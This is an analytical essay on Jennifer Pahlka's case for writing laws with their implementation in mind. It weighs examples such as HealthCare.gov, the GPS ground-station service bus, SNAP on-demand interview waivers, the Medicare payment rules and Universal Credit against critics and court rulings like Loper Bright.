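# Jennifer Pahlka's case for writing laws with their delivery in mind

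## Why laws fail between passage and delivery

Jennifer Pahlka is an American writer and former White House official who studies why government programs fall short of the laws behind them. In 2009 she founded Code for America, a nonprofit that brings technologists into state and local government, and led it for about ten years. She took leave in 2013 to serve as deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, where she helped set up the United States Digital Service, a team of technologists who work on federal agencies' systems. In 2020 she led a task force on California's unemployment insurance program, which had been overwhelmed by a tenfold rise in claims. Her book *Recoding America* came out in June 2023. The Volcker Alliance's *Board of Directors* page lists her as a director and as a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, and the Federation of American Scientists.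 According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Jennifer Pahlka* profile, she has also chaired the board of Recoding America, a fund to make state and federal government work better, since 2025. FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government* reported that the fund hopes to put $120 million into this work over six years.

*AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) defines state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. Pahlka thinks that American state capacity has declined, and that much of the problem is that the people who write laws and rules rarely learn from the people who handle delivery, which is the work of turning a policy into a service, payment or decision that reaches someone.

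The idea predates *Recoding America*. In *Delivery-Driven Government*, a short paper for Code for America, Pahlka (2018) asked governments to understand and meet users' needs, gather data on those users in real time, and keep revising policy and service together. In the acknowledgments, Code for America credits a blog post by Mike Bracken with inspiring the phrase and a 2015 talk by Jake Solomon with reinforcing the point. A sequel, Code for America's *Delivery-Driven Policy* (2019), turned from services to the policies behind them. It is an institutional paper, but Pahlka wrote some of the prose. When Kabaservice (2023), in *How government can succeed in the digital age, with Jennifer Pahlka*, read out a passage that also opens the 2019 paper, she said she had written it before the pandemic. She also said that the words "state capacity" probably appear nowhere in *Recoding America*, although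 the whole book argues for it. She uses the term freely in her later essays for Niskanen.

The 2019 paper also called this problem an implementation gap, meaning the difference between what a law or policy was meant to do and what it does in practice. California's Proposition 64 shows how wide the gap can get. It legalized marijuana and made hundreds of thousands of people eligible to clear old felony convictions. Pahlka told Kabaservice that a year after it passed, 23 people had applied. An applicant had to get forms from one office, file others elsewhere, wait, go to court, and then return papers to the people who had supplied the first set. She said no one had designed this process because it wasn't anyone's job.

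### The waterfall and the cycle

Pahlka borrows her explanation from software. Under the waterfall method, a team gathers requirements, then designs, builds and tests a system, and never returns to a finished stage. Users first use the product at the end. In an interview with Statecraft, a series from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), she applied the term "waterfall" to government as a whole. A legislature writes a law, agencies write regulations under it, and the work passes down until somebody builds the web form. The people at the bottom can see where users get stuck, but they have no way to tell the people who wrote the law.

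Pahlka's best-known example is HealthCare.gov, the federal site for buying health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Some staff wanted to open it to one kind of customer first and leave complicated cases to call centers and in-person help. They were told this was impossible. The team tried to handle every case from the start, and the site served eight people on its first day.

Pahlka wants to replace the waterfall process with a cycle. Code for America describes a process based on the assumption that policymakers will get things wrong the first time. A single team includes policy staff, designers, programmers, and specialists in procurement and compliance. They start small, put an early version in front of users, and change both the service and the policy based on what happens. They also build in monitoring so staff can see almost immediately where users succeed and fail.

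In a small California case from the 2019 paper, information traveled the other way, from the people delivering a policy to the people setting it. The state charged $25 for a copy of one's criminal record and waived the fee for people with low incomes, but getting the waiver took several rounds of mail. While putting the form online in 2017, a Code for America team discovered that the state's justice department used the national poverty line for everyone, which shut out people who were poor by the standards of San Francisco or Los Angeles. Officials worked out eligibility by hand and lacked the time to apply local thresholds, though they had no objection to them. The team added a menu of counties so the software could look up the threshold, and the policy changed.

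That is far from rewriting a statute, which a legislature cannot do every few weeks, and the early papers make fairly modest claims on this point. The 2018 paper recommends involving technologists even while legislators are drafting, but its description of continual adjustment refers to "low-level" policies and regulations.

### The GPS ground stations

Pahlka (2023) argues in *Culture eats policy*, which adapts part of her book, that writing laws loosely and letting the people who carry them out use their judgment fails as a remedy. Her example comes from Matthew Weaver of the US Digital Service, who went to help Raytheon, the company the Air Force had hired to write software for the next generation of GPS satellites. The project was late and over budget, and one of its several problems was that data took too long to travel between the satellites and the ground stations.

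A standard protocol for this job comes with almost every operating system. Raytheon's team used it, but then wrote software to take each message out of the protocol, recode it in another format and feed it to an enterprise service bus, a complex program for passing data between systems. The bus passed the data to another program, and then the sequence ran in reverse. The data arrived too late for the ground stations' calculations. The team knew the bus was a terrible idea, but their contract required it.

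Weaver traced the requirement upward. Read from the top down, it developed like this:

1. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 required each federal agency to have an "Information Technology Architecture", an overall plan for its systems. Neither this act nor any other law required a service bus.
2. The Chief Information Officers Council, which the White House convened, wrote a Federal Enterprise Architecture to coordinate the agencies' plans. Pahlka counts five mentions of the bus in it, all in charts or diagrams of components that could help systems work together.
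3. The Department of Defense derived its own architecture from the federal one, and took the bus to be required.
4. The Air Force derived an architecture from the department's, and issued further guidance under it.
5. Air Force contracting officers put the bus into the request for proposals and its requirements documents, and so into Raytheon's contract.

Weaver pointed out that the original document only suggested the bus. It stayed.

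Pahlka dates the federal document, which she says runs to 434 pages, to 1999, but she seems to have merged an early document with a later one. Strassmann (2011), in *Review of Federal Enterprise*, does place guidance from the council in that year. However, the 434-page document is a second version from January 2013, according to EAPAD's *Federal Enterprise Architecture Framework Version 2*, a page on an enterprise-architecture website. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Enterprise Architecture and E-Government* says the White House budget office started the Federal Enterprise Architecture in 2002. If the Air Force signed its contract before 2013, the requirement must have begun with an earlier text than the one in which Pahlka counted five mentions.

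The federal wording, as Pahlka describes it, is also less permissive than her conclusion suggests. She writes that the document required a "service-oriented architecture" and defined this in terms of a service bus. A Pentagon official who concluded that the bus was compulsory was reading too much into the text, but had some basis for doing so.

By June 2011, Strassmann reports, congressional auditors had found that none of the three military departments had shown a commitment to deploying an enterprise architecture. The Pentagon had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one of limited value. It could still bind contractors, even though the services had hardly adopted it.

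In her 2024 essay, Pahlka uses the term "cascade of rigidity" for the way laws that begin with room for judgment harden into strict rules as they pass down a bureaucracy. Each office, trying to please the one above it, writes guidance slightly more specific than what it received. Laws can also be too specific from the start, as with a federal waiver for food-benefit interviews that prescribed exactly how states must use it. Lawmakers avoided that mistake in the GPS case and the project still got stuck, so flexible wording in a law is not enough.

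Pahlka also cites the Federal Information Security Management Act, which gives agencies a menu of about 300 security measures. A competent team should choose those that suit its system, but government technologists tell her that they routinely have to implement all 300. The work can add months or years, and it takes time away from testing, which would do more for security.

Hiring follows the same pattern, although the law involved is not about technology. Federal law gives veterans extra points once they have passed a qualifying examination. Pahlka writes that personnel staff often replace the examination with a questionnaire in which applicants rate themselves, then search for matching keywords, which favors people who paste the job posting into their résumé. Staff then apply the preference to whoever remains. Managers often reject the resulting list, and almost half of openly competitive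 job announcements end with no hire. Managers also learn to distrust lists made up entirely of veterans, so the preference ends up hurting the people it was meant to help.

### Why civil servants follow the procedure

Pahlka thinks the officials in these stories act as they do because they answer to two systems of accountability, and the one the public sees has less power over their careers. She doesn't think they are lazy or stupid.

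Politicians hold civil servants accountable for outcomes. When HealthCare.gov failed, congressional committees held ten hearings in one month, while the people they summoned were working day and night to repair the site. Such hearings are humiliating, and officials can hardly explain on camera that a system failed because of a technical component such as an enterprise service bus. But legislators cannot fire a career civil servant or block a promotion.

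Federal employees answer for how they follow procedure to their own agency, its inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. These reviewers look for skipped steps and departures from standard practice, including legal ones. Employees can lose a raise, a promotion or a job over the findings. So an employee who needs the salary, or who wants to stay and pursue the agency's mission, has good reason to follow the procedure even when it is plainly damaging the project.

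Approval chains make this worse. Removing the service bus would have required the agreement of dozens of people, few of whom could judge whether it was a good idea. Any one of them could have blocked the removal without getting into trouble, whereas agreeing to it carried some risk. A manager at the Department of Veterans Affairs, whom Pahlka calls Kevin in her book, described the result. He said that if his superiors ordered a concrete boat, his team would build one, and its sinking would not be his fault.

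Pahlka says in the Kabaservice interview that people on other defense projects told her they pretended to have a service bus if anyone asked, which supports her reading. The rule that stopped one project was a formality on others, and she attributes the difference to how closely overseers were watching. If she is right, extra scrutiny, the usual response to a failing project, can take away the staff's freedom to fix it.

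Most of this evidence is testimony from people inside the system, many of them reformers. *Culture eats policy* gives no figures for how often officials suffer for breaking procedure. The incentive Pahlka describes is plausible and explains behavior that otherwise looks absurd, but her stories cannot show how much of government it affects.

### Vetoes and sabotage

These laws all passed, but many necessary reforms never do, Alec Stapp argues in IFP's *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2024), a largely admiring review of *Recoding America*. He lists five obstacles: the two chambers of Congress, the Senate filibuster, a separately elected president, policymaking through lawsuits, and the division of power between federal, state and local government. He notes that since 1981 one party has held the presidency, the House and sixty Senate seats only once, from July 2009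 to February 2010.

Stapp's test case is permits for power lines. Princeton researchers estimated that 80 percent of the emissions cuts expected from the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, could be lost unless the country more than doubled how fast it expands transmission. Stapp argues that Congress has to change the permitting laws because faster paperwork won't speed up construction enough. Senator Joe Manchin tried and failed to attach a broad permitting reform to larger bills, though smaller changes later passed that way.

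Pahlka points out in her book that the Congress of 2021 and 2022 was on course to pass well over two hundred laws, several of them enormous. This is good evidence against the view that gridlock explains everything. It doesn't answer Stapp, because the count leaves out bills that were blocked, and a law that passed may need one of those to work.

Statecraft asked Pahlka how leaders should deal with opponents who fight political battles through litigation. One of her examples was the National Environmental Policy Act, under which agencies review the environmental effects of projects. She said the law's drafters never asked for four-year reviews or thousand-page documents. Agencies built these up over time, partly because they expect to be sued and partly because they read their own procedures in the most demanding way possible, and the two causes reinforce each other. She would put one person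 in charge of a project across all the agencies involved. That person would find the few points where a lawsuit is likely, insist on excellent work there, and drop steps that no law requires and no opponent cares about.

This would probably save time, but it assumes that someone can predict what a lawsuit will target. Stapp's review suggests this is hard, because even very long environmental reviews leave something for a determined opponent to challenge. He wants Congress to restrict the lawsuits themselves, through shorter deadlines or limits on who may sue. Her reply would also leave in place the filibuster and the need to pass bills through two chambers. His objection means that better delivery cannot rescue a policy that still needs another law, but it doesn't refute her account of what happens to laws after passage, most of which he accepts.

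Sabotage, by contrast, happens after a law passes, which is the stage Pahlka's argument covers. She insists that nobody in the GPS case was trying to wreck the project. Code for America's 2019 paper concedes that opponents of a policy often derail it on purpose. "But much of the failure is not deliberate," it adds, and the rest of the paper deals with unintended failure. Neither the paper nor her later essays estimate how much of the failure is deliberate.

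Pahlka draws on *Implementation*, a 1973 study by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky of a federal development program in Oakland that failed. She concludes from it that separating policy from implementation causes most projects to fail. But in the passage she read aloud to Statecraft, Pressman and Wildavsky warn that people in a joint enterprise may want different things, and that coordinating them then means forcing them. Pahlka's answer is a leader with the authority to settle disputes and move the work along. On the GPS project, where everyone wanted working satellites, such a person might have removed the service bus in an afternoon. But when a state government or another agency wants the program to fail, the leader first needs power over the people blocking it.

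## Writing a law that an agency can carry out

Pahlka's advice on drafting is spread across several texts, most of them co-written. The longest is *The How We Need Now* (2024), a reform program that she and her British co-author, Andrew Greenway, wrote for the incoming Trump administration and Congress. Niskanen published it and followed it with *Crafting legislation to improve effective implementation* (2025), two pages of questions for people who write bills.

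Niskanen developed the questions with policy experts, congressional staff and agency staff. They fall into six groups: whether the intended outcome is clear, how the agency should handle trade-offs, whether implementers have tried out the text, whether the agency can do the work, how lessons will reach Congress, and whether oversight focuses on results or compliance. Niskanen presents the guide as a reference rather than a checklist and promises to revise it. Niskanen has so far offered no evidence that bills written this way turn out better. According to the Niskanen Center's *Key initiatives* page, a handbook on the same subject by Emily Tavoulareas came out in November 2026.

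Officials abroad have had similar ideas. Germany's National Regulatory Control Council, in *Content First, Legal Text Second* (2019), argued that a legally sound law can still be bad if authorities can't carry it out at a reasonable cost. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in *Legislation Checklists* (2023), asks drafters where they are most uncertain and how they will find out whether the law is working.

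### Bringing in delivery staff

In Congress, this job falls to the staff of the member or committee writing the bill. Niskanen advises them to ask someone who will have to implement the bill to read the language and explain how they would carry it out. If nobody at the agency is available, staff can ask a recent former employee or someone who has run a similar program. Niskanen also advises them to talk to their own office's caseworkers, who hear from constituents when a program goes wrong.

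The official channel for this is called technical assistance. Agencies sometimes draft the laws they will administer, but ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, reports that they more often comment on text when Congress asks. Patarino, Apter and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the TA leaves*, mapped the process for Niskanen using a survey, 15 interviews and a working group of former staff. It varies a great deal between agencies, but usually runs like this:

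1. A member's office or a committee sends draft text to the agency's congressional affairs office.
2. That office passes the text to the program offices concerned, which comment on the wording and on what the work would involve.
3. If the program offices disagree, the congressional affairs office negotiates a common answer or takes the dispute to senior leaders.
4. The agency's general counsel clears the answer, and it goes back to Congress. Most agencies won't tell anyone else in Congress that they have helped.

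Interviewees said a request takes three weeks to three months, though an urgent one can take days. When a bill affects several agencies, the White House budget office may step in to reconcile their views. This adds weeks, so some agencies avoid involving it. Many congressional staff call someone they trust instead.

The answers can be hard to interpret because they often mix comments on whether the bill would achieve its purpose, whether the agency could carry it out, and whether the administration likes it. An official who dislikes a bill may be tempted to describe the problem as technical. One agency now marks legal and policy edits in different colors. Another attaches a cover sheet stating its understanding of the bill's goal, so that congressional staff can quickly spot a misunderstanding. Patarino and colleagues also advise staff to say exactly what kind of comment they want and to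 talk to the agency before drafting any text.

Pahlka and Greenway point out that Congress asks for comments before the agency has started the work, so even a candid official doesn't know what will go wrong. A better process wouldn't remove this limit, which is their best reason for keeping detailed methods out of the law.

### Stating the outcome and leaving the method open

Niskanen asks drafters to define success and to measure it by a result rather than a step in the process. If two goals may conflict, drafters should tell the agency which comes first or authorize it to choose. San Francisco did not do this in 2017, when it banned city business with states that failed to support LGBTQ and abortion rights. Pahlka and Greenway report that staff applied for 538 waivers in a single year, and that the city dropped an LGBTQ-owned supplier because a company from a banned state had bought it.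 The city eventually repealed the ban, which had changed no state's policy.

The main example of an over-specified method comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit. Applicants must complete an interview. In California and many other states, offices set the time without asking the applicant, who was often at work or in class when the call came. To fix this, the US Department of Agriculture created a waiver that let states offer "on-demand" interviews, in which applicants call at any time during working hours.

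According to Code for America, the department defined an on-demand interview strictly and required a state or county to switch everyone over at once, because federal and state rules call for treating every client the same. California got the waiver in 2013, with two years to use it. It let its counties, which run the program, opt in. No county would risk an overnight change, and California lost the waiver in 2015 without using it. By 2019 only nine states were holding on-demand interviews.

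The waiver also discouraged practices that were already legal. States and counties had several ways to let clients start an interview without a waiver, but once an official definition existed, local offices came to believe it was the only permitted way. This is another example of the cascade of rigidity, except that here the federal department wrote the rigid version itself.

Code for America thinks the department could have avoided the failure by talking to eligibility offices while drafting, or by estimating how many states would sign up and investigating when fewer did. It admits it doesn't know the department's side. Its explanation is also incomplete, because the rule allowed a single California county to switch alone. Some of the state's 58 counties are tiny, and one of those could have gone first at little risk to the state, but none did. The all-at-once rule was probably a serious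 obstacle, but county workloads or lack of interest may have mattered too.

The department could have changed this waiver without a vote because no legislature wrote it. If Congress had put the same definition in a statute, fixing it would have required another law.

### Testing the draft on users

Code for America's success story is about the rules for the Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act, a 2015 law that changed how Medicare pays doctors in order to reward better care. The Department of Health and Human Services had to write the rules in 2016 and brought in a US Digital Service team led by Mina Hsiang.

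Hsiang asked for a first draft of the rules instead of waiting for the finished version. Her team used it to build rough versions of website features, tried them on real users and took the results back to the regulators. One prototype, a "setup wizard" to help doctors enroll, showed that the rule's enrollment categories overlapped. A doctor could belong to more than one, and some users ended up wrongly enrolled. The policy staff, who had not noticed the overlap on paper, changed the wording and later the criteria.

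The team also looked at the programs that the new one would replace. Doctors had uploaded data through a confusing system and, a year later, could download a PDF of charts. Only about 5 percent did. Code for America divides the cost of the feature by the number of doctors who collected their reports and gets about $1 million a report. That is hard to reconcile with the 5 percent figure, because Medicare deals with hundreds of thousands of doctors. Even 5 percent of just 100,000 would be 5,000 reports, which would cost $5 billion at that price. The reports were clearly unpopular, but the paper doesn't explain the million-dollar figure.

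The regulators responded by leaving the contents of the new report out of the final rule and agreeing on a process for working them out with doctors later in the year. Users also helped choose the program's name. The team surveyed 50 doctors in two days, found that many of the proposed names confused them, and settled on the Quality Payment Program.

Pahlka and Greenway give two more examples from the same project. The law exempted doctors who saw few Medicare patients, but officials first read it as requiring a full year of data from everyone to establish who qualified. Exempt doctors would have learned that they didn't need to report only after they had done all the reporting. The law also let small practices form "virtual groups", which staff took as an order to build a "Facebook for Doctors". A Digital Service staffer doubted this, so she broke protocol and called the House Office of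 the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills. They confirmed that Congress only wanted small practices to be able to report together. If the drafters had asked Medicare staff to talk through that clause before the law passed, they might well have discovered the misunderstanding then.

All of this comes from advocates of the method. Pahlka helped set up the Digital Service, and Code for America was promoting the approach. The paper reports that many regulators thought these were the best rules of their careers and that patients were getting better care, but it includes no measurements of care or comparison with rules written the usual way. The overlapping categories are better evidence, because the account shows how the test found a specific mistake and how the regulators responded. However, this is evidence only about regulations, because Congress had already passed the law without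 anyone testing the bill.

### Removing old mandates

Pahlka and Greenway want lawmakers to find one requirement to remove for every one they add. Agencies have to obey the instructions of every past Congress as well as the present one, so requirements accumulate. The Defense Department's main purchasing framework, for example, has grown from seven pages to more than 2,000.

Congressional staff once asked one of the two authors how to improve a failing agency. The author replied that they seemed to be looking for the right mandates and constraints to impose. The staffers agreed, and also agreed that Congress had been imposing them on the agency for decades and had made its performance worse each time. One agency head compared dealing with Congress to the children's game Mother May I, in which a player who moves without permission goes back to the start.

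Committees would have to remove most of the outdated or conflicting provisions, since an agency can't repeal a statute. Niskanen suggests that drafters ask the Congressional Research Service to look for them, or use AI tools their chamber has approved. Pahlka and Greenway note that a team in Ohio used AI to find two million words that the state could cut from its code.

Old legal text is easier to find than to remove. One of Pahlka and Greenway's candidates for removal is a Social Security death payment of $255 (they give it as $225), which Congress capped in 1954. It covers very little of a funeral that now costs almost $8,000, and administering it costs money. But abolishing it would take money from bereaved families, and few politicians want to campaign on that. Pahlka and Greenway concede that elected leaders run on what they will do, and that old rules have defenders. A one-for-one target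 also counts all rules equally, although dropping an unread report does not make up for adding a licensing system.

### Authority, time and money

On its *State Capacity Pillar 4* page, Niskanen calls for laws with clear goals, realistic timelines and the necessary authorities. The committees that write a program's law control its goals and timelines and most of its authorities, while appropriations committees control the money. Patarino and colleagues describe constant pressure to make a bill cost as little as possible, ideally nothing, because cheap bills attract votes. As a result, the agency gets a duty without the staff to carry it out.

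Pahlka and Greenway write that legislators often give agencies faster ways to hire or buy, then discover that hardly anyone uses them. Employees still have to answer to their inspector general for departing from normal practice, even when Congress has allowed it.

Agencies must follow procedures that take time drafters may not have considered. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency generally needs White House approval before it asks the same questions of ten or more members of the public. Pahlka and Greenway put the average wait at nine months. A law that gives an agency one year to launch a program with a new form could therefore leave three months for everything else. Agencies can get faster clearance for some kinds of user research, but Code for America doesn't explain how Hsiang's team questioned 50 doctors in two days. A drafter who wants an agency to test its work with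 users should find out whether the agency needs an exemption and, if so, write one into the bill.

Pahlka and Greenway draw on a June 2024 post from Pahlka's Substack, *Eating Policy*, which argues for funding a lasting team rather than a single large project. For those drafting a law, this mostly means asking whether the agency has people who understand the work well enough to direct contractors.

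### Open-ended laws after Loper Bright

When a law leaves the method open, officials have more to decide. National Review's *Congress Should Stop Passing the Buck to the Bureaucracy* objects on constitutional grounds that the lawmaking process is meant to force hard arguments into public view, and that when Congress avoids one with vague language, the argument moves to agency files and courtrooms.

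Pahlka would reply that Congress should be firm about the goal and flexible about the method, which is different from being vague. Patarino and colleagues also say that vague wording helps a bill pass and then hurts its implementation. But goals and methods are not always easy to separate. In the SNAP case, reformers saw treating every client the same as a procedural detail, while federal regulators saw it as fairness. How a doctor has to prove an exemption affects who leaves Medicare. Under Pahlka's approach, officials will make more of these choices.

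The courts have made this riskier. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service claimed that a 1976 law let it make fishing boats pay for the federal observers they carried. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* describes this as stretching the statute to a question its drafters never faced. The dispute became *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. The ruling ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

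*Statutory Hammers* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, takes the objection further, arguing that delegating important decisions is now "often closer to not legislating at all" because courts block so much of what agencies do. It proposes the statutory hammer, a default rule in the law that takes effect if the agency hasn't put its own in place.

Pahlka and Greenway accept that agencies can no longer guess what Congress meant and expect courts to uphold the guess. They want Congress to spell out what authority it is handing over, and the Foundation for American Innovation makes much the same case. *Loper Bright* allows this, since the Court said judges should respect discretion that a statute grants. A food-benefit law that explicitly let the department try different interview methods in different counties would be much safer in court than one without such a provision. The phone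 call that saved the Medicare rules would do little to persuade a judge, who has to go by the text.

Even when a law delegates clearly, opponents can delay an agency by suing on the ground that it skipped a step or explained itself badly. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025), Pahlka said that courts make too many decisions that belong with agencies, and that nobody can work in quick cycles while waiting for a ruling. She and Greenway want Congress to narrow the grounds for suing by amending the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules. That would help, but it leaves her method partly dependent on a contentious reform that Congress hasn't passed.

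Hammers may be useful in the meantime, but their default rules have to be detailed enough to work without the agency. Congress would therefore need to settle some of the method in advance, which Pahlka generally advises against. The New Zealand checklist suggests a way to do this without binding the agency to that method, by pairing broad principles with default rules that officials can adapt. The program could start under the default rules, which the agency could replace when it found something better.

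### Who in Congress would do this work

All these practices take staff time, and the legislative branch has about 1/120th as many staff as the executive branch. That ratio overstates the gap, because most executive employees deliver services and Congress doesn't need to match them. Turnover may be the more serious problem. Patarino and colleagues report that staff in members' personal offices stay for three years on average, so many leave before a law they worked on has taken full effect.

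Pahlka and Greenway propose adding staff to committees and to the offices that support Congress, including the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Office of the Legislative Counsel. They would also change staff training to cover how to write laws that survive *Loper Bright* and that agencies can carry out. They mention other people's proposals too, such as a Congressional Regulation Office and a chief data officer for the House. Schwartz (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for the Bipartisan Policy Center, likewise urged Congress to work more closely with agencies while it legislates and while they write rules.

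Americans for Prosperity's *Building Up Congress* (2025) accepts that Congress may need more resources but would first give committees back their control over bills. That is a fair challenge, since Pahlka and Greenway themselves say that members concentrate on new bills to get press coverage. Extra staff could just help them write more of these bills.

A specialist office might resist that pull better than a member's own staff. Brookings' *But Will It Work?* proposes that the Government Accountability Office analyze how major bills would be implemented before Congress votes, reasoning that many problems recur across programs and are predictable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* would give committees expert advisory councils, modeled partly on the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from the 1970s to the 1990s. In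 November 2026, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, *Restore the Office of Technology Assessment*, asked congressional leaders to reopen that office.

### What happened to the digital teams

The Medicare project also needed people inside the executive branch who could build a prototype from a draft rule. In December 2024, Pahlka and Greenway asked Congress to increase funding for the US Digital Service and the Technology Transformation Services, which included 18F, a team that built software for other agencies and advised them on buying it. By then, the Digital Service had lost its own appropriation and relied on agencies to pay for the staff they borrowed. Pahlka and Greenway thought this made it behave like a consultant who has to please the client.

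In January 2025 President Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service (the name used in *5 questions for Jennifer Pahlka*, 2025) and made it the base for his cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. The General Services Administration closed 18F at the start of March.

Pahlka had a mixed reaction that month. She said on Conversations with Tyler that the Digital Service had always had far less power than agencies' technology chiefs and purchasing rules, and that new teams achieve little unless someone dismantles the old structures around them. She thought government needed a shock and regretted that nobody had seriously tried an orderly one. But she said some of the cuts were in the wrong places, and she worried that people with specialized knowledge would be hard to get back.

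A committee that wanted to repeat the Medicare experiment would now have to look for that knowledge elsewhere. Some agencies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, have their own strong technical staff. Patarino and colleagues also point to Departure Dialogues, a project that recorded exit interviews with civil servants who left in 2025, as a model for how congressional staff writing a law about a program could reach people who once ran it.

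## Testing, funding and reviewing a law after it passes

Even after delivery staff have read a law and users have tried it, it will still contain mistakes, many of which appear only once the program is running. Pahlka and Greenway want agencies to find them through test-and-learn, running many small experiments on policy and delivery and expanding a change once there is good evidence that it works. They distinguish this from a pilot, in which the learning phase ends when roll-out begins, because a test-and-learn team keeps adjusting the program for as long as the program runs.

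They don't recommend this for everything. Building a submarine is complicated, but a waterfall approach can work well because engineers know the strength of steel and the pressure at depth and can plan most of the work in advance. A benefits program depends on how claimants, courts and purchasing offices will behave, which nobody can plan for in the same way.

A team must also be able to see what users are doing and respond quickly. When the US Digital Service joined the State Department's second attempt at online passport renewal, the software worked but lacked built-in monitoring, and the department could change its system only every two months. The Digital Service helped the department buy a platform that allowed continual changes, and it taught the department's staff to test the service with applicants.

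### Universal Credit

Pahlka and Greenway's main example is Universal Credit, which merged six British benefits for people of working age into one. After three years the program had spent £425 million and gone through five leaders, but no claimant had a working service.

The government then started again with a team of 15 that included policy staff, economists, designers, programmers, user researchers and people from front-line operations. A policy expert, a technologist and an operational leader ran it together. The minister gave them the goal of helping more people find more work while protecting those who couldn't work, and left the policy details to be settled along the way.

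The team tried a complete version of the service on 100 claimants in one small part of south London. Within weeks they found unexpected problems, including who counted as a couple. When they showed the minister a video of a couple using the service, he saw that the policy's assumptions about couples were wrong and changed the policy on the spot. This was easy because the team hadn't yet finalized the code or trained operational staff. They moved on to larger groups, then tested whether the service could expand nationally. It now serves more than five million households.

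This account comes from advocates of the method. They refer readers to an independent history by Nicholas Timmins for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, but it was published in 2016, before most of the expansion. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, was much more critical in 2018. It found that the department had failed to pay about a quarter of new claims in full and on time the year before, and that some claimants had suffered hardship. It thought the new system might cost more to run than the benefits it replaced. It also doubted that anyone could ever measure whether Universal Credit had raised employment, the outcome the minister had asked for.

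Some of the hardship came from decisions outside the delivery team's control. Ministers had designed the benefit so that new claimants waited five weeks or more for their first payment, and user research can't remove a feature that ministers want to keep. But late payments are a delivery problem, and they were still common years after the reset.

The reset produced a working service where there had been none, and the service coped when claims rose steeply during the pandemic. Pahlka and Greenway credit a way of working that let staff change policy directives in days. They may be right, but the program also got new people, new leadership and a different instruction from its minister, so it is hard to tell how much the small trials contributed.

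### Changing the rules during delivery

The London trial was lawful because Parliament had approved it through secondary legislation, which lets British departments fill in the details of an existing law. Parliament can accept or reject these measures but can't amend them, so they tend to pass quickly, at about 3,500 a year. The drawback is that members who dislike one provision have to accept it or reject the whole measure.

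Pahlka and Greenway say the United States has no such mechanism. Agencies fill in the details of laws by writing regulations, but that process is slower and easier to challenge in court. Congress used to pass frequent "technical corrections" bills to fix implementation problems, but does so less now that it packs so much into a few enormous bills. The committees that control spending can also give agencies instructions in budget bills and the accompanying reports. Pahlka and Greenway add that none of this helps much unless agencies are running tests and have something to tell Congress.

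Some policies can change without legislation. In California's criminal-record case, a menu of counties on an online form changed who could get a fee waived. Code for America reports that poor applicants had been waiting at least two weeks longer than people who paid, often while trying to pass a background check for a job. A friend who campaigned for criminal justice reform was astonished by the new rule, because advocates can spend years asking for such a change, and wanted to know how the team had persuaded the state. The team had made the fairer calculation as easy as the crude one, without setting out to persuade anyone.

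The method worked because the officials already had the authority to use local limits and didn't object to using them. Code for America doesn't say how many more people got the waiver. The method could also do harm, because an official could narrow eligibility with an equally small piece of code and the public might never notice.

### Trials and equal treatment

An agency that tests something on 100 people treats them differently from everyone else, which its rules may forbid, as they did with the food-benefit interviews.

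The federal regulators in that case had a reason, because a failed trial may leave participants without a payment they need for rent, and a successful one makes everyone else wait for the improvement. But uniform rules can also be unfair, as California's single income limit for the fee waiver was.

One answer, based on Universal Credit, is to get explicit legal permission for a trial in a small, defined area. An American legislature could write that permission into the statute. Permission alone wouldn't protect the people taking part, so the statute could also guarantee that nobody in a trial receives less, or waits longer, than under the old rules.

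### Paying for a lasting team

Continual testing requires a team that stays after launch, but the usual way of funding government software breaks that team up. Under what Pahlka and Greenway call the project model, an agency hires a contractor to build the system in a single waterfall process, then moves it to a separate maintenance budget with few staff. Overseers tend to see the resulting low spending as a sign of success. The software soon fails its users or falls out of date, and the agency asks for money to modernize it. In a 2023 Mathematica podcast interview, *Jennifer Pahlka on Government in the Digital Age*, Pahlka cites "Wong's Law", which holds that a new system to fix everything is always 18 to 24 months away.

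The product model steadily funds a lasting team that keeps improving the system. The team starts small, studying the problem and testing the riskiest part of the solution, such as whether two sets of data can be combined. It grows as it learns what it needs, and it doesn't shrink sharply after launch. Contractors usually do some of the work, but government staff decide what to build. Pahlka and Greenway wouldn't use this model for standard products like payroll software, which they think an agency should buy.

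Agencies can't make the change by themselves. Any request for technology money needs a detailed business case, so asking for $1 million to test an idea takes as long as asking for $100 million. Pahlka and Greenway write that many agency leaders find the smaller sum harder to get. Budget offices also expect more precision than anyone can honestly provide. A colleague of Pahlka and Greenway was told off for submitting a three-year budget with only zeros after the decimal point.

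Pahlka and Greenway also describe an engineer at the General Services Administration who tried to buy cloud computing about ten years earlier. The advantage of the cloud is that customers pay for what they use, but the contracting officer needed to know the amount in advance. "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags," the officer explained. Pahlka and Greenway want Congress to provide continuing funds for teams and flexible money that agencies can spend on experiments before they expand a program.

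They argue that the product model is cheaper in the long run. They illustrate this with graphs that they say are entirely fictional, but they also cite real cases. New Jersey's unemployment insurance team made improvements every few days during the pandemic and afterward, and the US Department of Labor praised the result. The Australian state of New South Wales set up a Digital Restart Fund in 2019 with $100 million, which has since grown to $2.1 billion. The fund limits each bid to A$20 million to keep out giant contracts. By the end of the 2022/23 financial year, it had invested in nearly 300 projects, with an average return of almost three times their cost. That figure comes from a government publication called *Success Stories*, which is unlikely to feature projects that lost money.

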